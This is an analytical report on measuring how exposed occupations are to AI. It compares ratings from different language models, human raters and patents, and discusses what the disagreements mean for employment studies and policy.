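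A task with an average of 5.5 scores 50. A one-point disagreement on one of the eight scales changes the task's score by only 1.4 points. Part of the index's stability may therefore come from replacing the 2023 rubric's all-or-nothing threshold with graded scores. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), which rates the tasks in a British survey of workers, also adapts the 2023 rubric to allow partial exposure.

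Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used Gemini 3.8 Flash for their main results and repeated the ratings with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. The three models agreed closely.

| Pair of models | Correlation of task scores | Correlation of occupation scores | Same answer on the physical filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.898 | 0.971 | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 | 0.870 | 0.965 | 94.1% |
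| GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 | 0.868 | 0.970 | 93.6% |

The average occupation scored 29.0 with Gemini, 29.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 33.1 with GLM-5.3. The highest average is about 1.14 times the lowest, compared with 3.6 times in Yin and colleagues' experiment. GLM-5.3 has a higher average because it scored non-physical tasks higher.

### Why this agreement doesn't refute the original finding

The correlation of 0.97 is for whole occupations and ignores differences in level, while the agreement rate of 57% is for labels on single tasks, so comparing the two doesn't show that the disagreement has gone away. A closer comparison is with the correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 that Ogut and Yin reported for occupation scores from the original four models. By this measure, the new index is more stable, but the old one was already fairly stable.

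Much of the agreement on tasks comes from the physical filter. In Gemini's ratings, 43.9% of tasks score zero and the others average 52.0. This split alone produces a variance of 0.439 × 0.561 × 52.0², or about 666, out of a total of 28.9², or about 835. The filter therefore accounts for roughly 80% of the variance in Gemini's ratings.

If Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna had agreed on the filter as often as they did, but their scores for the remaining tasks had been unrelated, their task scores would still correlate at about 0.74. The actual correlation is 0.898, so their scores probably agree to some extent on non-physical work too. Calculating the correlation only for tasks that both models classified as non-physical would show how much.

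Averaging also reduces disagreement. Each task score combines eight ratings, and each occupation has about 20 tasks on average, so some of the errors cancel. This helps explain why the correlations are higher for occupations than for tasks. Averaging over tasks also stabilised Yin and colleagues' occupation scores, but each of their task scores came from a single label.

All three models are also newer than the ones Yin and colleagues tested, and none is a version of Claude, which gave the highest scores in the original experiment. Developers may have made their models more alike, or the new comparison may have left out the model most likely to disagree.

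Most importantly, the new index measures something else. Across all tasks, its occupation scores have a correlation of 0.912 with GPT-4's beta, but when Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink recalculated both measures from non-physical tasks only, the correlation fell to 0.379. On those tasks, the new index had a correlation of 0.005 with GPT-4's gamma and −0.102 with the beta from human raters. The indices all give low scores to dishwashers and stonemasons, but their scores for office work are at most weakly related.

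Chief executives and musicians, for example, have high exposure under GPT-4's ratings but low scores on the new index, because people judge their results subjectively and their working environment is hard to simulate. Power plant operators have low exposure under GPT-4's ratings but high scores on the new index. They write little text, but they monitor instruments that give immediate feedback. A researcher who switched to the new index because models agree on it would get more consistent results, but would be measuring something different.

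### Seven models with and without evidence

The MIT index of November 2026 stays closer to the original question. Mouchel and colleagues kept the four labels and the requirement that AI halve the time a task takes, but rewrote the rubric for the AI systems of 2026. Seven models, two from Nvidia and one each from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, rated 18,796 combinations of task and occupation. All seven are open-weight, meaning their developers have published the parameters so that anyone can run them.

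Each model rated every task twice, once with extra evidence and once without. The evidence was up to five passages from news articles and research abstracts, plus facts about the occupation, such as how often workers talk face to face. In the version with evidence, the model was also told to split the task into two to five smaller steps and base its label on the steps that take up most of the time. Under this rule, if a nurse spends most of a task examining the patient, AI help with the notes isn't enough to make the task count as exposed.

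The new rubric also gives more guidance on the kind of work that divided Claude and Gemini. Planning, drafting messages and coordinating people through ordinary office software count as E1. Work counts as E0 if most of the time goes on live interaction that drafting or planning can't speed up.

More detailed instructions didn't eliminate the disagreement. With evidence, the models' average task scores ranged from 0.205 to 0.369, a 1.8-fold difference. Alibaba's Qwen3 gave the lowest average, and the other six fell between 0.288 and 0.369. These averages give half credit to tool-dependent tasks, which narrows the gap whenever models disagree only about whether a task needs added software. So it isn't clear that the new rubric made the models agree more than Yin and colleagues' models did.

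The results also suggest that models may disagree more because of later training than because of their original training data. DeepSeek and Nvidia made two of the other models by training Qwen models further, yet these gave much higher averages than Qwen3. The two may have started from an older Qwen release, though.

With the evidence, the average score of the seven models fell from 0.465 to 0.311, compared with 0.348 for the GPT-4 benchmark. The number of US workers in occupations with scores above 0.5 fell from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. Both versions used the same models and rubric, so what a model receives along with the question can matter as much as the choice of model. But Mouchel and colleagues added the passages, the workplace facts and the instruction to divide tasks all at once, so they can't tell which of these lowered the scores.

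The passages are also biased, because most of the news comes from English-language business and technology outlets, which cover AI in offices better than AI in physical work. Adding the passages lowered exposure ratings proportionally more for low-wage occupations than for high-wage ones. This may be because ratings partly reflect which uses of AI people write about, but the instruction to focus on the most time-consuming steps could also explain it.

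### The test against Claude usage

Mouchel and colleagues checked whether each index gives higher scores to tasks people use Claude for. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen task with recorded use scores higher than a randomly chosen task without it, counting ties as half. An index that carries no information about use gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

| Index | All tasks | Only tasks GPT-4 rated as exposed | Average task score |
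|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 benchmark | 0.766 | 0.543 | 0.348 |
| Seven models, no evidence | 0.813 | 0.653 | 0.465 |
| Seven models, no evidence, fitted to usage | 0.821 | 0.670 | 0.377 |
| Seven models, with evidence | 0.797 | 0.642 | 0.311 |
| Seven models, with evidence, fitted to usage | 0.791 | 0.642 | 0.257 |

The second column is more informative because it removes the advantage GPT-4 gets from the usage measure's filter. Among the tasks GPT-4 rated as exposed, its choice between E1 and the tool-dependent labels barely helps to predict which ones people use Claude for. The seven models' average predicts this better, even when the researchers round it to the three values GPT-4's scores can take, though rounding lowers the results to between 0.598 and 0.639.

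The versions without evidence ranked tasks slightly better than those with it, although they also gave higher scores overall. Across occupations, however, evidence raised the correlation between scores and usage from 0.602 to 0.662 before any fitting. The order of occupations hardly changed, so the improvement came from changes in the spacing between their scores.

Fitting the index to usage gives more weight to the models whose scores match usage best. Most tasks had no recorded use, so low ratings usually matched the data, and Qwen3, the strictest model, received just over half of the total weight. The fitted index rated 304 of the 1,288 tasks with recorded use as E0, compared with 159 for the unfitted version.

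### The weight given to tool-dependent tasks

Beta gives half credit to tasks that need added software or image capabilities. The most important result comes from Mouchel and colleagues, who varied this credit from 0 to 1 and counted the workers in occupations with scores above 0.5. The table shows these counts in millions of US workers, out of roughly 130 million.

| Credit for tool-dependent tasks | GPT-4 benchmark | Seven models, with evidence | The same, fitted to usage |
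|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With GPT-4's labels unchanged, the count rises from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, or from about 4% of workers to 57%, because many occupations consist largely of tool-dependent tasks. If workers in an occupation spend 20% of their time on E1 tasks, 60% on tool-dependent tasks and 20% on E0 tasks, the occupation's score is 0.2 + 0.6 × credit. The score ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 and exceeds 0.5 only if the credit is more than one half, at which point all of the occupation's workers are counted.

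The newer models' counts vary much less with the credit given to tool-dependent tasks, because these models use the tool-dependent labels for only 12% to 24% of tasks. The seven newer models find more than twice as many highly exposed workers as GPT-4 if only direct exposure counts (alpha), but about a third fewer if tool-dependent tasks count fully (gamma). The measure a study reports can therefore determine whether newer models appear to find more or less exposure than GPT-4.

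The order of occupations changes too. The fitted index and the GPT-4 benchmark have a rank correlation of 0.92 when indirect exposure gets the usual half credit, but 0.54 when only direct exposure counts.

GPT-4's scores correlate best with Claude usage across occupations when the credit is one half (0.640, compared with 0.511 for no credit and 0.582 for full credit). But usage reflects only what people do with the software they have now, so it can't settle how much credit to give.

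Of the tasks GPT-4 labelled tool-dependent, 41% moved to E0 in the fitted index, 41% stayed tool-dependent and 18% moved to E1. Preparing legal briefs moved to E1, for example, while presenting a case to a jury moved to E0. Most of the changed labels therefore mean that software would not halve the time a task takes, rather than that software that was missing before now exists. However, the fitted index favours a strict model, and Claude may have moved many more tasks to E1.

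Because the MIT group changed the rubric, the models and the prompt together, the comparison with GPT-4 can't show which change mattered most.

### Whether a model repeats its own ratings

The same model may also label a task E1 on one run and E2 on the next, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable word, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable words more often. Some of the apparent disagreement between models may therefore come from this randomness.

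The closest thing to a test is earlier work by the MIT group. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, published in May 2026, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi raised the temperature from 0 to 1 and compared the labels. More than 20% of the labels changed when no evidence was supplied, but fewer than 1.6% did with retrieved evidence, workplace facts and reasoning instructions.

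If GPT-5 and Gemini were as inconsistent as the model without evidence, randomness could explain much of their disagreement on individual tasks. A model that changes 20% of its labels agrees with itself 80% of the time, and two models with the same tendencies would agree with each other no more often. The best pair in Yin and colleagues' experiment agreed on 73% of tasks. But random changes largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, so they can't explain why one model's average was 3.6 times another's. GPT-5 and Gemini may also be more consistent than the smaller models used at MIT, and changing the temperature is not the same as repeating a rating under identical settings.

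A stable label can still be wrong, because the same passages and instructions may lead a model to the same mistake every time. To test quality, the May study had five people choose between the label made with evidence and the label made without it for 200 tasks on which the two differed. They did not see the models' reasons. The majority preferred the label made with evidence in 70.1% of cases and the other label in 24.3%.

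This is weak support, because the five people were authors and members of the research group, and they agreed with one another only moderately (kappa of 0.36). According to the study's abstract, human and automatic judges both showed a preference of over 72%, which is slightly higher than the majority vote the study reports for the human judges. Mouchel and colleagues ran similar comparisons for the November index but did not use them as evidence, partly because they had chosen cases where their own labels had a visible advantage.

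The November index doesn't test repeatability either, because each model rated each task once per version. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink set the temperature to 0 for their main ratings, which reduces randomness but doesn't show how close the model was to choosing another score.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers have not yet tested the idea that newer models know about newer capabilities, but they could do so by giving an old model and a new one two versions of the rubric, one describing the AI of 2023 and the other the AI of 2026. If the new model gives higher scores than the old one even for the 2023 system, it is a more generous rater or knows more about what that system could do. If it gives higher scores only for the 2026 system, the difference reflects changes in the technology. The description of the 2026 system would have to be detailed, because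 the old model would have nothing else to base its ratings on.

To test whether a better rubric makes the models agree, researchers would need to have the same models rate tasks under different rubrics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 could use the MIT rubric, or the three newer models could use the 2023 rubric. For supervision, researchers could split each management task into its paperwork and its conversations and ask the models to label each part separately. If Claude and Gemini then agree on both parts, they disagreed before because they weighted the parts differently.

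Differences in training data are the hardest explanation to test, because the developers of the leading models don't publish the text they train on. Researchers could instead train several copies of an open model on different collections of writing about AI at work, then compare the copies' ratings.

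## Exposure scores based on human judgement, patents and combined measures

In 2023, human raters and GPT-4 disagreed on labels about as often as the newer models disagree with each other. Several older exposure scores that involved no language model are almost unrelated to one another, partly because they measure different technologies. The scores that do agree may do so mainly because they all rate mental work highly, and averaging them wouldn't remove a mistake they share.

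### How closely people agreed with GPT-4

Eloundou and colleagues compared the human labels with GPT-4's in three ways, depending on how much credit tool-dependent tasks receive.

| Credit for tool-dependent tasks | Same answer | Correlation across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (alpha) | 80.8% | 0.223 |
| Half (beta) | 65.6% | 0.591 |
| Full (gamma) | 82.1% | 0.654 |

The middle row keeps all three labels separate. Its figure of 65.6% is near the centre of the 57% to 73% range for GPT-5, Gemini and Claude.

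The first row has a high agreement rate but a very low correlation. Because few tasks count as directly exposed (E1), chance alone would produce agreement of about 75%. For every 100 tasks, people labelled 15 as E1 and GPT-4 labelled 14, but the agreement rate implies that only about five were the same tasks. Claude and Gemini probably show the opposite pattern, in which the totals are very different but Claude also labelled most of Gemini's exposed tasks as exposed.

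People and GPT-4 agreed much better on whether any AI-based system could help, as the last row shows. People, like AI models, seem to find it hard to distinguish what a chatbot can do alone from what it can do with added software. But some of the disagreement comes from the procedure, since people mostly labelled general activities and GPT-4 labelled specific tasks.

Human and GPT-4 ratings differ widely for some occupations. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink point out that medical transcriptionists have a beta of 0.23 with the human ratings and 0.87 with GPT-4's. The choice of rater also affects how exposure varies with the preparation a job requires. With the human labels, average alpha rises from 0.11 in jobs that take one to two years of preparation to 0.23 in jobs that take four years or more, but with GPT-4's labels it falls from 0.14 to 0.13.

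Eloundou and colleagues' agreement figures don't measure agreement between individual human raters, so they can't show whether AI models disagree more than informed people would. People may not agree much more than the models do, since five colleagues in the MIT group's May study agreed only moderately on which of two labels suited a task.

### The ILO's use of human ratings

The ILO tried to tie AI ratings to human judgement. Its 2023 index relied mainly on GPT-4, according to *Workers' exposure to AI*, but the 2025 version added a survey of workers and a review by experts. Harrington reports in *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs* that the exercise covered nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments. The ILO then used several AI tools to extend the survey answers to other work and balance the differences between workers' and experts' ratings. *ILO Working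 Paper*, a summary from the European University Institute, calls these tools "impartial arbiters".

*Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) sorts occupations into four levels of exposure. It reports that about 25% of the world's workers are in jobs with some exposure and 3.3% are in the highest category.

This kind of calibration can correct a model whose ratings are generally too high or too low. If a model's ratings average 0.5 on the surveyed tasks and people's average 0.3, researchers can lower its ratings for the remaining tasks as well. That could remove much of the gap between Claude and Gemini. It wouldn't help where a model gives high ratings to the wrong tasks among those that nobody surveyed.

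The human ratings may also be wrong. The ILO warns in its brief that workers often misjudge what technology can do, out of fear or unfamiliarity, and that experts may be too optimistic about AI. The ILO drew on Polish labour data, and it notes that people with the same job title can do quite different tasks in different countries. An AI tool may not be impartial either, given how much Yin and colleagues' models differed, but using several tools makes the result depend less on any one of them.

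### Scores from abilities and from patents

Two other widely used scores don't use ratings from a language model. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published one of them in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes how it works. Felten, Raj and Seamans chose ten applications in which AI was advancing quickly, such as translation, image recognition and reading comprehension. They then surveyed 2,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The survey covered 52 human abilities listed in O*NET, from oral comprehension to arm-hand steadiness, and asked whether each application could be used for each ability. An occupation's score is the average of its abilities' ratings, weighted by how important and how common each ability is in the job.

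Michael Webb's 2020 score uses the text of patents. Webb used keywords such as "neural network" to find AI patents, then extracted verb-object pairs from their titles. For instance, a title about diagnosing disease would yield "diagnose, disease". He extracted similar pairs from about 18,000 O*NET task descriptions, grouped related nouns together, and measured how often the patents' pairs appeared in each job's tasks. Anyone who repeats these steps with the same patents should get the same scores, because no person or AI model rates the tasks. But the scores depend on the choice of keywords and on what inventors patent. Steele and Cruz note that software built on top of chatbots is hard to patent, while robots and scientific instruments are easier.

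*Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compared both scores with the GPT-4 benchmark across 773 occupations. It also compared all three with an index of how much cognitive ability each job requires.

| Score | Correlation with Felten's | Correlation with GPT-4's | Correlation with cognitive ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | – | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 benchmark | 0.86 | – | 0.70 |
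| Webb | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.13 |

The correlation of 0.86 does not necessarily contradict Eloundou and colleagues, who found little relationship between their scores and Felten's. They used an earlier version of his index and held several other exposure measures constant, which removes much of what the two sets of scores have in common.

Webb's scores are almost unrelated to the other two. Ogut and Yin found the same when they looked for a single factor behind six measures. Felten's index was as closely related to that factor as the four language models' scores were, while Webb's scores had a correlation of 0.07 with it. They attributed the gap to Webb's scores capturing a different kind of exposure rather than to measurement error.

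Evidence on robots supports this interpretation. Webb also used patents to score exposure to robots, and *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 across 332 occupations between those scores and an Anthropic index based on ratings of individual tasks. Matching patents to tasks can therefore give results similar to rating the tasks, at least for a technology that clearly applies to physical work. This makes it more likely that the near-zero correlations arise because AI patents describe different technology from the chatbots that the other scores cover.

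### Seven measures for choosing a career

Steele and Cruz compared seven measures of exposure to give students and career changers a usable guide. Two of the measures draw on records of AI use. One is Massenkoff and McCrory's, and the other is Steele and Cruz's own, which combines Claude and ChatGPT data. These two have a correlation of 0.89, as expected for measures that share a source.

Two of the other five measures predate the era of language models. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to extend the labels to 702 occupations. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues had online workers use a 23-factor rubric to judge how suitable work activities were for machine learning. The table shows the highest-ranked occupation on each of the five measures and the correlations between exposure and wages reported in the ILO's brief.

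| Measure | Most exposed occupation | Correlation with wages |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Telemarketer | −0.56 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Mechanical drafter | −0.07 |
| Webb | Wastewater treatment operator | 0.27 |
| Felten and colleagues | Genetic counselor | 0.54 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Telephone operator | 0.42 |

For Eloundou and colleagues, Steele and Cruz used a separate score for how fully a language model could automate a job.

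Low-paid workers are the most exposed according to the first measure and among the least exposed according to the last two. Steele and Cruz found that the three oldest measures corresponded very little with each other or with the later ones. Among measures that don't share usage data, Felten's scores and those of Eloundou and colleagues matched most closely, even though Felten's rely on crowd workers' judgements about abilities and Eloundou and colleagues' on GPT-4's ratings of tasks.

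To give career seekers a single figure, Steele and Cruz put the measures on a common scale and averaged five of them. They left out Massenkoff and McCrory's because it largely duplicated their own, and Frey and Osborne's because it was the oldest and most unusual. By this average, healthcare practice has the most jobs with above-median pay and below-median exposure. They report that including Frey and Osborne's scores barely changes their recommendations.

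An average is harder to interpret when its parts measure different things. If Webb's scores reflect patented technology and Felten's reflect language and reasoning software, a middling average could mean moderate exposure to both, or high exposure to one and none to the other, a difference that would matter to a student choosing a career.

### Rai's argument that the scores measure mental work

Agreement between scores has its own problem. Rai argues that Felten's index and the GPT-4 benchmark largely relabel how cognitive a job is, and add little that is specific to AI. His main test uses wages, in an equation of this kind:

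wage = constant + b × exposure score + c × cognitive ability + error

Without the cognitive term, b is positive for both scores, so more exposed jobs pay more. Adding the term makes b negative, so among jobs that need similar cognitive ability, the more exposed ones pay less. Controlling instead for how routine a job is barely changes b. Webb's score has a weaker relationship with wages, which doesn't reverse under either control.

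Rai also re-examined a gap in wage trends that opened between high- and low-scoring jobs before ChatGPT's release. The gap almost disappears once he controls for cognitive ability. A study that used either score without that control could therefore attribute to AI wage changes that affected mental work in general.

The correlations behind the argument are less conclusive. If AI helps most with mental work, an accurate exposure score should be strongly related to cognitive ability, and controlling for that ability would remove part of what the score is meant to measure. Felten's index is also built from ratings of human abilities, so some overlap with an ability index is almost inevitable. A correlation of 0.70 means that cognitive ability accounts for only about half the variation in GPT-4's scores. The correlation of −0.83 between those scores and an index of manual ability is better evidence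 for Rai's word "largely", since it means that manual ability accounts for about 69% of the variation.

Webb's score passes Rai's test because it has no relationship with cognitive ability, but a list of random numbers would pass for the same reason. Rai acknowledges that nobody has tested whether Webb's score measures AI exposure well. Steele and Cruz cite a study of American job postings from 2010 to 2018 in which Felten's scores were somewhat better than Webb's at predicting which firms would advertise more AI-related jobs.

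*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) gives Rai's argument some support. Across 11 indices, a single component called "cognitive AI relevance" accounts for 62% of the variation. However, some of the 11 are variants of the same scores, which makes a common component look larger. A second component separates indices of how AI could assist workers from indices of how it could replace them, so the scores do more than rank jobs by mental effort.

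Rai didn't test the scores from GPT-5, Gemini or Claude. If his argument applies to them too, the high correlations between their scores may mostly reflect the easy distinction between mental and physical jobs.

### Combining scores to predict unemployment

Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested whether exposure scores predict who loses work. They collected monthly records from every state's unemployment insurance office from 2010 to 2020 and calculated a risk for each occupational group:

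unemployment risk = people receiving benefits / (people receiving benefits + people employed)

If 500 people from an occupational group receive benefits in a state and 9,500 have jobs, the risk is 5%.

The tested scores had little in common. On average, one score explained 11% of the variation in another. None predicted unemployment risk well. The best explained 10.7% of its variation across occupations, states and months, and Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1%. A regression that combined 12 scores explained 29.8%. Education, skills, state and time of year explained 57.4% without the scores and 75.5% with them.

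Lund and colleagues present this result as a reason for policymakers not to rely on a single score. But the regression weights the scores to best fit the unemployment data, rather than averaging them, and some weights are negative. In the version without controls, computer use has a weight of 0.77 and the 2023 language-model scores have a weight of −0.16. Higher exposure to language models therefore went with slightly lower unemployment risk, once the other scores were held constant. The data also end two years before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether any of these scores predicts job losses from generative AI.

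The improvement may also be partly an artefact. The unemployment data cover only broad occupational groups, and the standard classification has just 22 of these outside the military. If each group has one value for each score, an ordinary regression on 12 columns of random numbers would, on average, explain about 57% (12/21) of the variation in the groups' average risks. Frank and colleagues found similar gains on records they had held back, but that check wouldn't detect the problem if those records came from the same occupational groups. A stricter test would leave out whole groups and predict their unemployment risk.

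### What averaging can't remove

An average of several raters, such as the MIT group's seven-model index, works better the less their errors have in common. Suppose each of n raters has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r. The variance of the average's error is

s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first doesn't. The table shows how much of a single rater's error variance is left.

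| Raters averaged | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 63% | 93% |
| 7 | 14% | 57% | 91% |
| 12 | 8% | 54% | 91% |

Averaging scores from several language models reduces the effect of mistakes that only one model makes, such as misreading a task about ventilators. But if every model overrates office work because so much writing about AI concerns offices, the average overrates it too, and the models' agreement makes the average look more trustworthy than it is. Adding more language models does little to fix this.

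Adding human ratings or patents would help more, since their errors probably have different causes. But these measures often cover a different technology too, as Webb's does, so when one diverges, a researcher can't easily tell whether the cause is error or the difference in technology. One way around this is to separate the technologies. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares what AI can do in nine cognitive, social and physical domains with what each occupation requires. Its results distinguish occupations exposed mainly to language and reasoning systems from those exposed mainly to robotics and machine vision.

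## What the disagreement means for published findings and for policy

Estimates of how many jobs are exposed to AI depend heavily on which model rates the tasks, but comparisons between broad kinds of work depend on it much less. Three well-known studies of AI and employment mostly make such comparisons. In each, the choice of data or control variables affects the results at least as much as the choice of rating model probably would. Yin and colleagues recommend that researchers report results from several models. This would show which findings depend on the choice of model, but not which model is right.

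### Who uses the scores

Yin writes in IZA World of Labor that international organisations, consulting firms, financial institutions and governments use exposure scores to forecast disruption, identify vulnerable sectors and design retraining. Not all of these organisations depend on a single model. The ILO combined AI ratings with a worker survey and expert review, and the OECD compares what AI can do with what each occupation requires. Anthropic relies more directly on one model, using GPT-4's beta scores to show what AI could theoretically do. By that measure, AI could do 90% of the tasks in office and administrative jobs.

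California's employment department is a partner in the California Unemployment AI Tracker, which follows unemployment insurance claims by workers' exposure to AI. Equitable Growth reports that the tracker showed more claims among highly exposed workers who were highly educated, worked in technology or worked in San Francisco. Its creators caution that other changes in the economy could explain the pattern. The results could also depend on the choice of exposure score. A tracker that used Claude's ratings would count many managers as highly exposed, while one that used Gemini's would exclude most of them from that group.

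The 2023 scores also reach policy through other research. Lund and colleagues describe a Danish study that used the scores to decide which occupations to track. It had to leave out occupations without a clean match in the international classification of jobs. A British study first had to convert American occupation codes into British ones. Another paper cites only studies that build on the scores, so its readers may never learn that an AI model from 2023 rated the tasks.

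### The employment gap among young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) studied the records of millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. It sorted occupations into five groups by GPT-4's beta score and used Claude conversations as a second measure of exposure. By September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen 16% in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed, after controlling for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers remained stable.

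The updated version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the data to June 2026 and reports a 19% gap in young people's employment between more and less exposed jobs. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap came from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving. The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

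Only the first of the two headline figures, 16% and 19%, controls for changes at the firm level, so comparing them doesn't show how much the gap grew. Measured the same way as the 19% figure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that the estimates with firm-level controls have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

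Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the 2026 analysis with five other exposure measures. With each one, young people's employment fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed group and grew in the least exposed groups. This is good evidence that the finding doesn't depend on GPT-4 alone. But three of the five measures are versions of Felten's index, and none comes from a newer model applying the 2023 rubric. Given Yin and colleagues' results, that test is still needed.

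New ratings would probably change the size of the gap more than its direction. The study uses only the order of occupations, and Ogut and Yin found correlations of about 0.9 between different models' scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.9 means that about a sixth of the occupations in the two most exposed groups would drop out when a different model does the rating. That change would narrow the gap from 19% to about 14% if all occupations were equally large and each one that moved into or out of the two most exposed groups had grown or shrunk at the average rate for its old group.

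Managers and supervisors are the most likely to switch exposure groups. The 2025 paper places production supervisors in the middle group and marketing and sales managers in the second most exposed group. Employment of young people grew among the supervisors and fell among the marketing and sales managers. Claude's ratings would probably move the supervisors up, and Gemini's would probably move the marketing managers down. Either change would narrow the gap in young people's employment growth between more and less exposed jobs, but probably not by much, because few people aged 22 to 25 are managers.

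Control variables have a larger effect. The table shows how much less young people's employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Control variables | Difference in growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 (4.6) |
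| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) |

Controlling for education halves the estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that this control may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is best at the kind of knowledge taught in formal education. The control may also remove the effect of something else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The researchers therefore treat the estimates with and without it as a range and describe their findings as early indicators, not as proof that AI caused the gap.

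The choice of employment data matters even more. For 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where it was not statistically significant. ADP's sample contains more large firms and more exposed occupations than the economy as a whole. Both figures use the same exposure scores, so changing the rating model would not close the gap between the two datasets.

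One of the study's findings does depend on a single model. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks rather than to help with them, and Claude itself sorted the conversations into these two kinds. The pattern also appears in later releases of the data, but nobody has checked whether another model would sort the conversations the same way.

### Jobs that weakened before ChatGPT

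*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used the 2023 scores and reached a more sceptical conclusion. It calculated unemployment risk from monthly state insurance records for January 2015 to October 2025. Workers in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk than other workers, but that advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and their risk levelled off afterwards. The paper also used more than ten million LinkedIn profiles to show that graduates from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier graduates to enter exposed jobs. This shortfall also began before ChatGPT.

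Rising interest rates fit the timing better. Frank and colleagues found a large and significant additional effect of exposure after ChatGPT's release, but it was no longer significant when they let the effect of interest rates differ between more and less exposed jobs.

They report that the pattern also holds with several other exposure scores, including one based on Claude use. Newer models' ratings would probably not overturn it either. The rating model affects which jobs count as exposed, but not when people in those jobs claimed benefits. The insurance records also cover only broad occupational groups, so disagreements about individual occupations partly cancel out. Computer work ranks highest and construction lowest. A different model might change the rank of management, which is a group of its own, but unemployment risk also rose early in computing, office support, business and engineering.

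Frank and colleagues and Brynjolfsson and colleagues both use the 2023 scores, so the rating model can't explain why their conclusions differ. One likely reason is that they measure different outcomes. Frank and colleagues use unemployment insurance records, which mainly cover people who have lost a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use ADP data and found that employers were hiring fewer young people. Many of the young people who weren't hired would never appear in the insurance records.

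They also interpret the years before ChatGPT differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and then declined. But they find that young workers in those jobs had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022, then fell about 17 points further behind. If the decline had only been a correction after the pandemic, it should have stopped at the earlier level. Frank and colleagues reply that the gap widened gradually instead of jumping when ChatGPT appeared, and that it shrinks after controlling for education. They think this points to a weak job market for new graduates in general.

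### An employment study that used two rating models

Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, come closest to doing what Yin and colleagues advise, though they wrote their paper first. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet what percentage of each O*NET task AI could do at five stages of its development, from the machine learning that preceded ChatGPT to autonomous agents. They used the government's monthly Current Population Survey to compare employment in late 2022 and early 2023 with employment two years later.

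Claude gave higher scores at every stage, as its successor did in Yin and colleagues' experiment. For systems that handle both text and images, the average occupation scored 56% with Claude and 48% with GPT-4o. This difference is much smaller than the 3.6-fold gap, but the models, prompt and scale were different.

The table shows the change in employment associated with a ten-point larger rise in exposure between the first and third stages. The figures are in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

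| Control variables | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.7 (1.3) | −0.7 (1.4) |
| Workers' characteristics | −4.7 (2.0) | −6.0 (1.8) |
| Workers' characteristics and type of task | −5.6 (2.0) | −8.5 (1.9) |

With all the controls, both models' scores have a statistically significant relationship with employment, but without them neither model's scores show one. Claude's estimate with all the controls is about one and a half times GPT-4o's, so the controls affect the result more than the choice between these two models does. Lund and colleagues cite the range of 5.6 to 8.5 points as some of the first evidence that an updated exposure measure predicts what happens to workers. This claim is too strong because the relationship appears only with controls.

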